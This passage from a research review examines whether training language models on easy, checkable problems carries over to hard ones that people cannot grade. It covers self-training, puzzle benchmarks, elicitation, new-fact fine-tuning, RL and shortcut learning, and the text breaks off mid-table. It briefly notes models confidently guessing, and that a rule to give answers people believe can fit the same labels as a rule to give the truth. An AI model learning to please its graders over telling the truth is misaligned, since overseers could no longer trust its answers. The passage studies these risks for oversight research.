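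The experiment by Ye and colleagues is strong evidence that transformers (the standard design of language models) can do more than match fragments of their training data, though the researchers do not claim that their results apply directly to large general-purpose models. *Faith and Fate* showed that extensive training on a task does not guarantee that a model learns a general method, but this later experiment shows that a model can learn something close to one from suitable data.

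### Repeated self-training

A model can also learn to solve longer problems by training on its own answers. A model trained on 16-digit addition often gets 17-digit addition right, and Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They have the model answer 50,000 problems with 17 digits, add those answers to the training data and train it again. The retrained model then answers 18-digit problems, and so on. Nobody supplies correct answers after the initial training.

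| Task | Longest labelled problems | Reached with high accuracy | How they removed bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits written in reverse | 16 digits | 100 digits | No filter |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | 120 digits | No filter |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Dropped answers that were too short |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Dropped short answers and kept those on which models agreed |
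| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Kept answers on which models agreed |

Reversed addition is easier for a model because the model writes the last digit first, as people do on paper, so each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. On the harder tasks, wrong answers got into the training data and made the next model worse, and that model then produced more of them. Without a filter, accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

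Lee and colleagues filtered out most wrong answers by checking whether models agreed. Five models trained from different random starting points averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number. Among the answers that at least four of the five models gave, 93.3% were correct. The models made different mistakes, so their wrong answers seldom matched.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to what oversight would need, because it reaches far beyond the labelled problems without any hard labels. But it depends on conditions that may be difficult to meet elsewhere. The researchers had to raise the difficulty in very small steps. For multiplication, going straight from five-digit to six-digit pairs worked poorly, so they lengthened one number at a time. Dropping short answers works because longer problems have longer answers. Agreement between models is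 a good sign of correctness only while their mistakes differ. If they all learned the same wrong rule, the filter would keep the wrong answers and the next round of training would reinforce them.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that even reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. Most of the debate that followed was about two of the puzzles.

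In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 8 disks take 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

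The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy eventually dropped to about zero on every puzzle as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help on Hanoi or on a puzzle with jumping checkers. They failed to carry out the method, so finding it was not the main obstacle, at least on those two puzzles.

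Days later, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment makes these objections:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the test counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures.
- A long list of Hanoi moves can exceed a model's output limit, and models sometimes cut the list short on purpose.
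- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones. He ran only a few trials.
- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule.

The objection about River Crossing is correct. Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible puzzles and points out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings. The revision also drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

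Output limits do not explain the failures on smaller Hanoi puzzles. Lawsen estimates that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before 9. He suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 disks the first wrong move usually came after about 40 moves, and stopping early cannot cause a wrong move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer ran out of space in a similar test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, goes wrong at move 23 of a 7-disk puzzle and stops at move 63 as if it had solved the puzzle, which takes 127 moves.

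Compounding error alone does not explain these results either. A first mistake after about 40 moves suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate a model would solve the 31-move puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Individual moves seem to become less reliable as the puzzle grows, much as individual operations did in the school mathematics experiment.

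Random token choice does not cause these failures. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer has many chances for an unlucky choice. But when the Apple team turned this randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 failed at 8 disks, where it had previously solved 18.2% of puzzles.

The program-writing test measures whether a model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. A model can know the standard recursive solution, which appears in many textbooks, and still lose track of the disks while writing out hundreds of moves. The program may be all that anyone needs in practice, but the Apple team replies that it wanted to know whether the models could carry out the steps themselves.

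### A later test with Gemini 2.5 Pro

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. For Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request, so that no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as 4 disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

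On River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The 100-pair solution is longer, at 197 trips, but much easier to find because it repeats one routine, in which two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back. With a three-person boat, no such routine exists, and very few sequences of crossings work.

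Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with small River Crossing puzzles of two or three pairs, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three. So the early failure on this puzzle was specific to particular models, not a general limit. The failure on Hanoi was more persistent, but a 2025 result cannot show where later models fail.

### What puzzles can show about other hard problems

Generated problems are good for testing whether a model can apply a known rule more times than it did in training. The prompt contains every rule and fact, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure, and an exact checker can find the first wrong step. But a model's familiarity with a puzzle can still affect how well it does. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models did badly on River Crossing partly because large versions are rare on the web.

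Difficult research problems seldom differ from easy ones only in the number of steps. A difficult problem may depend on a fact the model never learned or an idea nobody has had, and training on longer addition problems would supply neither. A model's collapse on puzzles also doesn't directly predict failure at research, because a researcher can break the work into parts, check intermediate results and use a program for the mechanical steps, which the single-answer puzzle tests didn't allow.

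Puzzles also differ from the problems that matter most for oversight, because a program can check every move exactly. Developers can use those checks to discard wrong solutions or train directly on hard puzzles, so they don't need to rely on transfer from easy ones. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that such step-by-step checking may not be possible in less structured fields.

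## Hard problems that need knowledge or skills the easy ones lack

If training on easy problems only brings out what a model already has, as Hase and colleagues suggest, it can help with a hard problem only when the model already has every fact, concept and technique the problem requires. This elicitation argument does not establish which hard problems meet that condition. A large language model has learned from far more text than any person could read, so it may already have what it needs for problems that people cannot grade. Researchers also dispute the premise, because some kinds of training may also add skills.

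### A missing fact and a missing technique

Suppose the easy questions ask which country a large city is in, and the hard ones ask which county a small village is in. Training on the easy questions can teach a model to answer with a place name and to use the geography it has already learned. But if the village never appeared in its training data, practice with large cities won't teach it the county. The model can't work out the answer from anything else it has learned, even by reasoning for longer, so it would have to look the village up.

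Now suppose the questions are about strings made of the letters c, a and t, and ask how many strings of a given length contain at least one pair of identical neighbours. For length 3, a model can list all 27 strings and count 15. For length 20 there are about 3.5 billion strings, so listing them is hopeless. The quick method is to count the strings without such a pair and subtract. The first letter can be any of three, and each later letter can be either of the two that differ from the one before it:

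3²⁰ − 3 × 2¹⁹ = 3,486,784,401 − 1,572,864 = 3,485,211,537

A model can solve all the short problems by listing, so training on correct labels for them won't necessarily teach it the subtraction method. Still, a missing technique is a less firm limit than a missing fact. Unlike the county, the subtraction method follows from what the model has already learned about counting, so a model that tries many approaches might discover it.

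### Concepts the model already has

Labels on easy problems tell a model what the task is, as well as giving it practice. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested how far elicitation gets without any labels. In their method, a pretrained model labels a set of examples itself, and an algorithm searches for the labelling with the highest score:

score = α · Σ log P(label | example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

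The first term is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which tends to happen when the labels follow a single idea that the model knows. The second term penalises contradictions, such as preferring answer A to answer B and also B to A. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

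Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for this method. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. Llama 70B was instructed only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. The model could surely have picked out the poems that mention the sun if asked, but it had no information that those poems counted as better.

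A few labelled easy pairs would probably reveal the rule, which elicitation without labels cannot do. Easy labels would not help if the hidden preference changed only the labels of hard cases.

The same method succeeded on a task that people find difficult. Each example was a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the model had to pick the one more likely to be by the man. It reached about 80% accuracy, the same as after training on the correct labels. Five human annotators got about 60% on a sample of 100 pairs. That estimate has a standard error of about five points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model also did worse when prompted with the annotators' labels than when it found its own.

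Wen and colleagues could measure this success because the bloggers had stated their own gender. The result shows that a model can represent a concept more accurately than the people supervising it do, and that training can bring the concept out without their labels. The poem test shows that this works only if the model would naturally apply the user's intended concept to the task.

The researchers also used the method with a much larger model, the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, to label 5,000 pairs of answers by how helpful, harmless and honest they were. An assistant trained with those labels scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

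### Facts that are new to the model

If a model lacks a fact, developers can try to add it by fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of doing this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, using short factual questions about people, places and organisations.

They first tested which facts the model could recall. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different solved examples. From each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They divided the known facts by how reliably the model recalled them.

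Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of facts and tested them on other facts. Each cell in the table gives accuracy at the best stopping point, followed by accuracy after 50 passes through the training data, when the model had learned all of it.

| Training facts | Test facts it always recalled | Test facts it sometimes recalled | Test facts it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
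| Always recalled | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 0.6% → 0.7% |
| Sometimes recalled | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 1.0% → 1.3% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 0.6% → 3.2% |

The right-hand column fits the elicitation argument. No training set raised accuracy on unknown facts above 3.2%. Low accuracy is partly built into the definition of "unknown", because the model had already failed on these facts 170 times. Fine-tuning could still have uncovered knowledge that the ten prompts had missed, but it uncovered very little.

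The middle column shows that the choice of training facts matters even when the model has the knowledge. On facts it recalled less reliably, the model scored about ten points lower after training on the facts it recalled best than after training on other facts it recalled less reliably. So easy examples may not bring out everything a model has learned, even in simple recall.

The bottom row shows the cost of teaching new facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and by the time it had learned them all, it was getting almost half of its best-known facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a regression:

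accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set consisting of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning a training set of only unknown facts therefore lowers the score by about eight points. The effect was smaller but still present for question types that were not in the training set, so learning where an obscure village is can make the model worse at recalling who founded a company.

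Either stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage, but neither gives the model the missing knowledge. The team tested only one model, on questions with very short answers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Another option is to state the missing information in the prompt, but models don't always use it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, rewrote competition mathematics problems so that each stated an invented rule. One such rule was that you count a number's divisors by adding one to each exponent in its prime factorization and then summing the results, when you should actually multiply them. For 12, which is 2² × 3, the invented rule gives 3 + 2 = 5, but the model multiplied as usual and answered 6. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on the ordinary test and 41.2% on the altered problems.

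Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems and their solutions. Three PhD students judged about 95% of a sample of 50 to be solvable, so faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the drop. But a rule that contradicts what the model has learned is harder for it to handle than a fact it has never seen.

### Confident answers without the knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, "Where is Benedict located?" The model had not learned the expected answer, Hubbard County, and its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. All are places, so the model had learned what kind of answer the question called for but not which one was right. Someone who saw only the answer "Texas" couldn't tell whether the model had learned the fact.

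Fine-tuning can encourage such guesses by training a model to give answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research which found that a model faced with an unfamiliar question imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers were specific and confident, its guess will be too.

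Easy training sets also teach a model to always give an answer. People choose the problems because they know the answers, so every label is a definite answer and "I don't know" is never the correct response. The habit carries over to problems the model can't solve, where it starts to do harm.

Gekhman and colleagues tried to correct this behavior. In a training set of half known and half unknown facts, they replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". With the original labels, the model answered every test question and got 43% right. With the new labels, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22.

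The researchers needed an answer key to find out which facts the model did not know. When people can't grade the hard problems, a developer could still train the model to say "I don't know" on easy questions it gets wrong, but that habit would also have to carry over to the hard ones.

### When every attempt fails

A missing technique is different from a missing fact, because a model might find the technique by trial and error. In reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics or code, the model typically makes several attempts at each problem. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common method, then compares the attempts at the same problem:

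advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

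With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 12.5% | 88% |

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about one group in 63 contains anything to learn from. The model may be able to solve the problem, but training almost never has a success to reward.

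Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, scrambled a solved 2×2 Rubik's Cube with one, two or three turns and asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to restore it. The model solved 4% of the three-turn cubes before RL and only 14% after. The researchers then trained small networks of about 10,000 parameters each, which could try far more moves because each attempt took so little compute. After the language model learned from the networks' solutions and went through RL again, it solved 90% of the three-turn cubes.

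So the model could learn the task but had rarely found a solution by itself. The remedy required both a program that could check every attempt and demonstrations from networks that had already mastered the hard cubes.

### How easier problems can raise the success rate

Training on easier problems first is another way to get past the early failures. Suppose a hard problem requires three skills, and the model applies each one correctly 10% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the problem in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, attempts. On easier problems that need only one of the skills, it succeeds 10% of the time, so a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success. If training on these problems raises each skill to 50%, the success rate on the hard problem rises to 12.5%, and most groups of 16 attempts at it will contain a success.

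The result depends on the easy problems covering all three skills. If they cover only two and the third stays at 10%, the hard problem's success rate rises to 2.5%, so about a third of groups of 16 contain a success. If the model can't apply the third skill at all, the rate stays at zero however good it gets at the other two.

A developer can use this improvement in two ways. The first is to continue with RL on the hard problems, which works only if something can check the answers. A learned reward model could do the checking if its scores stayed accurate on the hard problems. The second is to stop after the easy problems and use the model as it is. Only the second is easy-to-hard transfer, and in this example the resulting model fails seven times out of eight.

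### Does RL add abilities or make them more reliable?

If RL makes a model better only at what it could already sometimes do, the elicitation argument applies to RL as well. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images.

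The RL-trained models did better than the base models with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

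An invented case with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but the model has lost the rare approach that sometimes solved problem B.

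With many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one sound solution. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The team also found that the base model was likely to write the same solutions as an RL-trained model, though they checked this on only two problems.

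By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned something new. Models can therefore learn new skills from demonstrations, but demonstrations for problems beyond human ability would have to come from another AI system.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, gives evidence that RL can do more than make existing abilities a little more reliable. It introduces *DELTA*, a test that includes families of artificial programming problems that the pretrained model fails to solve even with many attempts. During RL, the reward stays near zero for a long time, then rises abruptly until the model solves almost all of the problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond what its base version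 can do when the training follows a curriculum.

Part of the disagreement is over what it means to have an ability. A model that fails a thousand times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so RL may have started from very rare successes. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. They regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic, but a model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts has the ability only in a weak sense.

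Both results can be true. Yue and colleagues mostly studied RL on standard problems, many of which the base models could already solve, so the training may have done little to encourage new methods. *DELTA* instead uses problems that the model can't solve with any familiar method. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would take models past what their base versions can do.

Better single-attempt accuracy is useful to overseers who can't tell which of 128 attempts is right, even if the model already had the ability. But the sudden success on *DELTA* comes from RL on the hard problems themselves, with a program checking the answers, so it doesn't show that training on easy problems alone would have been enough.

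### Problems that need a new method

A new problem can require different methods from the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of generated mathematics problems, has separate categories for some of these differences. Its compositional problems require a model to combine strategies it has learned separately, such as finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials. Its transformative problems require a different way of thinking. For example, a model may practise counting words by working through fixed cases, then face a problem where the clever solution is to reason in reverse. The earlier problem about strings of c, a and t requires a similar change of approach.

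The elicitation argument applies differently to the two kinds of problem. In a compositional problem, the easy training has covered all the parts, and the model has to combine them. In a transformative problem, the method that the easy training rewarded may be the wrong place to start. Practice could even hurt if RL strengthens that method and the model stops trying others, as with problem B in the invented case above.

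Ordinary collections of mathematics problems mix many topics and levels, so it is hard to tell which skill a model lacks when it fails. *OMEGA*'s problems are more controlled, which makes failures easier to interpret.

### Training at five levels of difficulty

Chen and colleagues tested RL on competition mathematics problems of varying difficulty, using two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the problems into five levels by the kind of thinking required. Level 1 problems require applying a basic rule directly, level 3 problems require a plan that links several concepts, and level 5 problems require reasoning from first principles, such as constructing a proof or a counterexample. Harder levels therefore require different skills, not just more steps.

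The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each level. In their first comparison, the larger model's score on level 5, the hardest problems, stayed at 52% after training on level 1, the easiest, and rose to 64% after training on level 5. But the copy trained on level 5 was tested on the same questions it had trained on, so its score partly reflects practice with them.

A second comparison used separate test problems. These are the scores on the hardest level:

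| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 1 | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 2 | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 3 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Level 4 | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Level 5 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

For the smaller model, training on level 1 recovered 40% of the supervision gap (the SGR), and training on level 3 recovered 90%. This looks like the decline with distance in difficulty that Kordi and colleagues found, although here even the easiest problems brought a gain. For the larger model, training on level 5 added only 2.5 points, so there was almost no gain for easier training to recover.

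Chen and colleagues' test is too small to establish their conclusion that models trained on easy problems fail to generalise to harder ones. The scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, so each score has a standard error of seven or eight points. Training on level 5 instead of level 1 changes the score by six questions for the smaller model and one for the larger. The researchers also picked the best version of each trained model by its score on this same test, which somewhat inflates all the gains over the untrained model.

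The pattern was clearer when they varied subject matter instead of difficulty. They trained both models on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested them on problems increasingly unlike those. On the most similar problems, the larger model scored 7.25 points higher than its untrained version. The gain shrank steadily as the problems became less similar, and on the least similar ones the model scored 2.5 points lower than its untrained version. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. With 80 problems in each test, the losses are only two or three questions, but both models show the same decline.

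### How far a learned technique carries

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, tested what a model learns from individual programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on 64 contest problems with Python solutions. For each problem, they prepared four tests, each less similar to it than the last. The first requires the same solution in C++ instead of Python. The second has a completely new story but needs the same program. The third is a different problem from the same family of algorithms, and the fourth is an unrelated problem.

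One study compared supervised fine-tuning on model solutions with RL on the same problems. For a fair comparison, it used the point in each training run where the model solved about 60% of the training problems.

| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem in C++ | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| Same task, new story | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Same family of algorithms | 24% | 19% | 33% |
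| Unrelated problem | 22% | 22% | 35% |

After supervised fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared when the problem's story changed. The model had learned to match algorithms to familiar texts, and it often picked the wrong algorithm when the text was new. RL improved performance on a wider range of problems, but the gain was at least as large on unrelated problems (13 points) as on problems from the same family (9 points). Much of the gain on unrelated problems therefore probably came from general improvement at programming rather than from the particular techniques in the training problems.

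The third and fourth tests contain somewhat harder problems on average, but distance in this study is not a scale of difficulty. Each test has 64 problems, so differences of a few points are uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 training problems, RL kept its lead on the closer tests, but the methods performed about equally on the distant ones.

Another experiment on missing techniques used RL to train a model on problems it had failed in all 32 attempts before training. Progress was slow at first because rewards were rare, but occasional successes gradually built up. (A run of 32 failures is compatible with a success rate as high as 9%, so the model may have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally from the start.) Once the model had learned the problems, most of the transfer was again to close variants.

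In the other experiment, they added a hint to each training problem that supplied the missing technique, either as an outline of the algorithm or as its key idea. The model reached the 60% mark in 60 or 70 training steps instead of 170. It did about as well on the close variants as it had after RL without hints, but worse on the two more distant tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the hints made successful attempts easier to find but tied what the model learned to the particular problem.

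A solved example in the prompt can also supply a technique. When the example came from the matching training problem, and so contained the method the new problem needed, the model solved 63% of the problems with a new story, compared with 29% without an example. When the example shared only a family of algorithms with the new problem, accuracy was 17%, lower than the 24% without an example.

### Easy training that did carry over

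Training carried over better in the Rubik's Cube experiment. Wang and colleagues took models trained on lightly scrambled cubes and tested them, without further training, on cubes scrambled with more turns.

| Turns in the training cubes | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | – | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | – | – | 58% | 45% |

The untrained model solved 4% of both two-turn and three-turn cubes, so even training on single turns brought a large gain on harder cubes. Training on three turns carried over to four and five, but success fell as the gap between training and test cubes grew. The model that solved 90% of three-turn cubes solved half that share of five-turn cubes.

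The figures don't include a model trained on cubes with four or five turns, so the SGR is unknown. The number of turns may also overstate how much harder the harder cubes are. If the scrambling turns are random, some cancel out, and a cube with four turns can be only two moves from solved.

The Rubik's Cube suits training on easy problems because the same few kinds of turn solve every scramble. A model can learn what each turn does from lightly scrambled cubes, and harder ones involve no other rules. It still has to find a longer sequence of turns to solve them.

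## Shortcuts that work on easy problems and fail on hard ones

Many tasks, unlike the Rubik's Cube, have a shortcut that gives the right answer to most of the easy problems. A model that learns the shortcut can fail on harder problems even if it has all the knowledge they require.

### Several rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a model has to decide whether a word problem calls for addition or subtraction. One problem reads, "Ana has 4 pens and Ben has 3 more than Ana. How many does Ben have?" The intended rule is to work out who has more pens. A shortcut is to add when the problem contains the word "more" and subtract when it contains "fewer". Both rules work here, but the shortcut fails on "Ana has 7 pens, which is 3 more than Ben has. How many does Ben have?"

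Suppose the two rules agree on 980 of 1,000 easy problems, but on only half of the hard ones, which are worded less directly. A model that learned the shortcut would get 98% of the easy problems right and 50% of the hard ones, no better than tossing a coin. A test on new easy problems would not reveal this, because the model would get about 98% of those right too.

Of the 1,000 problems, only the 20 on which the rules disagree provide evidence about which rule is intended. Some pairs of rules never disagree on the easy problems. For example, if people label those problems without mistakes, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would believe" fit the labels equally well.

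Wrong labels make the 20 cases harder to find. If 3% of the easy labels are wrong at random, the intended rule disagrees with 30 labels and the shortcut with about 49. About 29 of those 49 are labelling errors, so someone checking them would mostly find bad labels. Someone who knew the error rate was exactly 3% would notice that 49 is too many, but an error rate of 5% would explain them all. Errors that aren't random can be worse. If hurried labellers also go by the word "more", they will mislabel exactly the 20 problems where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, and the shortcut will fit the labels perfectly.

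### Why training tends to find the simpler rule

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it from the input. Networks often rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts better. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a small network preferred an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time to a difficult one that matched it 90% of the time, though it used the difficult feature when the easy one predicted poorly.

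When both features predict perfectly, a network can rely on the easy one alone. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used pairs of images in which a handwritten 0 always came with a photo of a car and a 1 with a photo of a truck. The trained networks used only the digit, and changing the photo did not change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on these images do learn the photo feature internally. In the 2020 experiment with the 80% and 90% features, by contrast, researchers could reliably find the difficult feature inside the network only when the network was using it. The difference matters because later training could more easily get a network to use a feature it has already learned.

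Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference by treating learning as data compression. Their ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest

total cost = L + N · D

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label needed to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. With correct labels, the intended rule in the pens example has a D of 0, and the shortcut has

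D = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.141

Over 1,000 problems, the shortcut therefore needs 141 extra bits to account for its mistakes. If the intended rule takes 500 more bits to describe, the learner switches to it only after about 3,500 problems. With 3% of the labels wrong, the intended rule's advantage shrinks to 0.087 bits per problem, and the switch comes after about 5,800 problems. If the two rules agree on every easy problem, the learner never switches.

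Real networks don't make this calculation, but in tests with coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one rule to another in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more training data can make performance worse, because with enough examples it becomes worthwhile to learn a complicated cue that exists only in the training data, such as a set of watermarks.

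The description length L depends on what the model has already learned. The intended rule has a short description for a pretrained model that already represents who has more pens, but a longer one for a network trained from scratch, which also has to learn that representation. Easy labels are therefore more likely to elicit the intended rule instead of a shortcut when that rule is simple for the model.

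A preference for simple rules is also useful. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that it is one reason networks generalise at all, because vast numbers of complicated rules fit any training set. The strength of the preference depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the activation function, which transforms each unit's output, and identified tasks on which the usual preference is too strong.

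*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with plain feed-forward networks on artificial rules of adjustable complexity. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but had more trouble learning complicated rules, even highly predictive ones. In the pens example, the same tendency could lead a transformer to ignore the 20 cases that matter along with the 30 wrong labels. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the differences in results may not be due to design alone.

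### Word overlap instead of meaning

In natural language inference, a language model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" implies "The pilot thanked the nurse" but not "The nurse thanked the pilot". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second.

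In MNLI, a standard training set, they counted 2,158 examples that supported this shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. The contradicting share is about 11%, compared with 2% in the pens example. But in 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contained a negation such as "not", so a model could handle them by adding a second shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues then generated HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. Word-overlap shortcuts give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it was almost perfect where the shortcuts work, but it scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three groups of pairs where they fail. A model that was guessing would score about 50%, so these results suggest that BERT was consistently following the wrong rule.

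BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. It did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, yet it got 0% on HANS pairs that swapped the two. It had not learned from the MNLI labels to apply that knowledge to inference. HANS is also harder for people than MNLI, but unlike BERT, crowd workers did about as well where the shortcuts fail (77%) as where they work (75%).

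### Logic learned as a statistical pattern

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found shortcuts in a task where the correct method is explicit. Each problem consists of facts, if-then rules and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement follows from the facts and rules. To show that BERT had enough capacity for the task, the researchers set its weights by hand, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps.

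They then trained BERT in the usual way on problems of zero to six steps. One set came from a program that picked facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. Another came from a program that first decided which statements were true and then wrote rules to match. The same reasoning solves both sets, but a model trained on the first did much worse on the second when the problems took many steps:

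| Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
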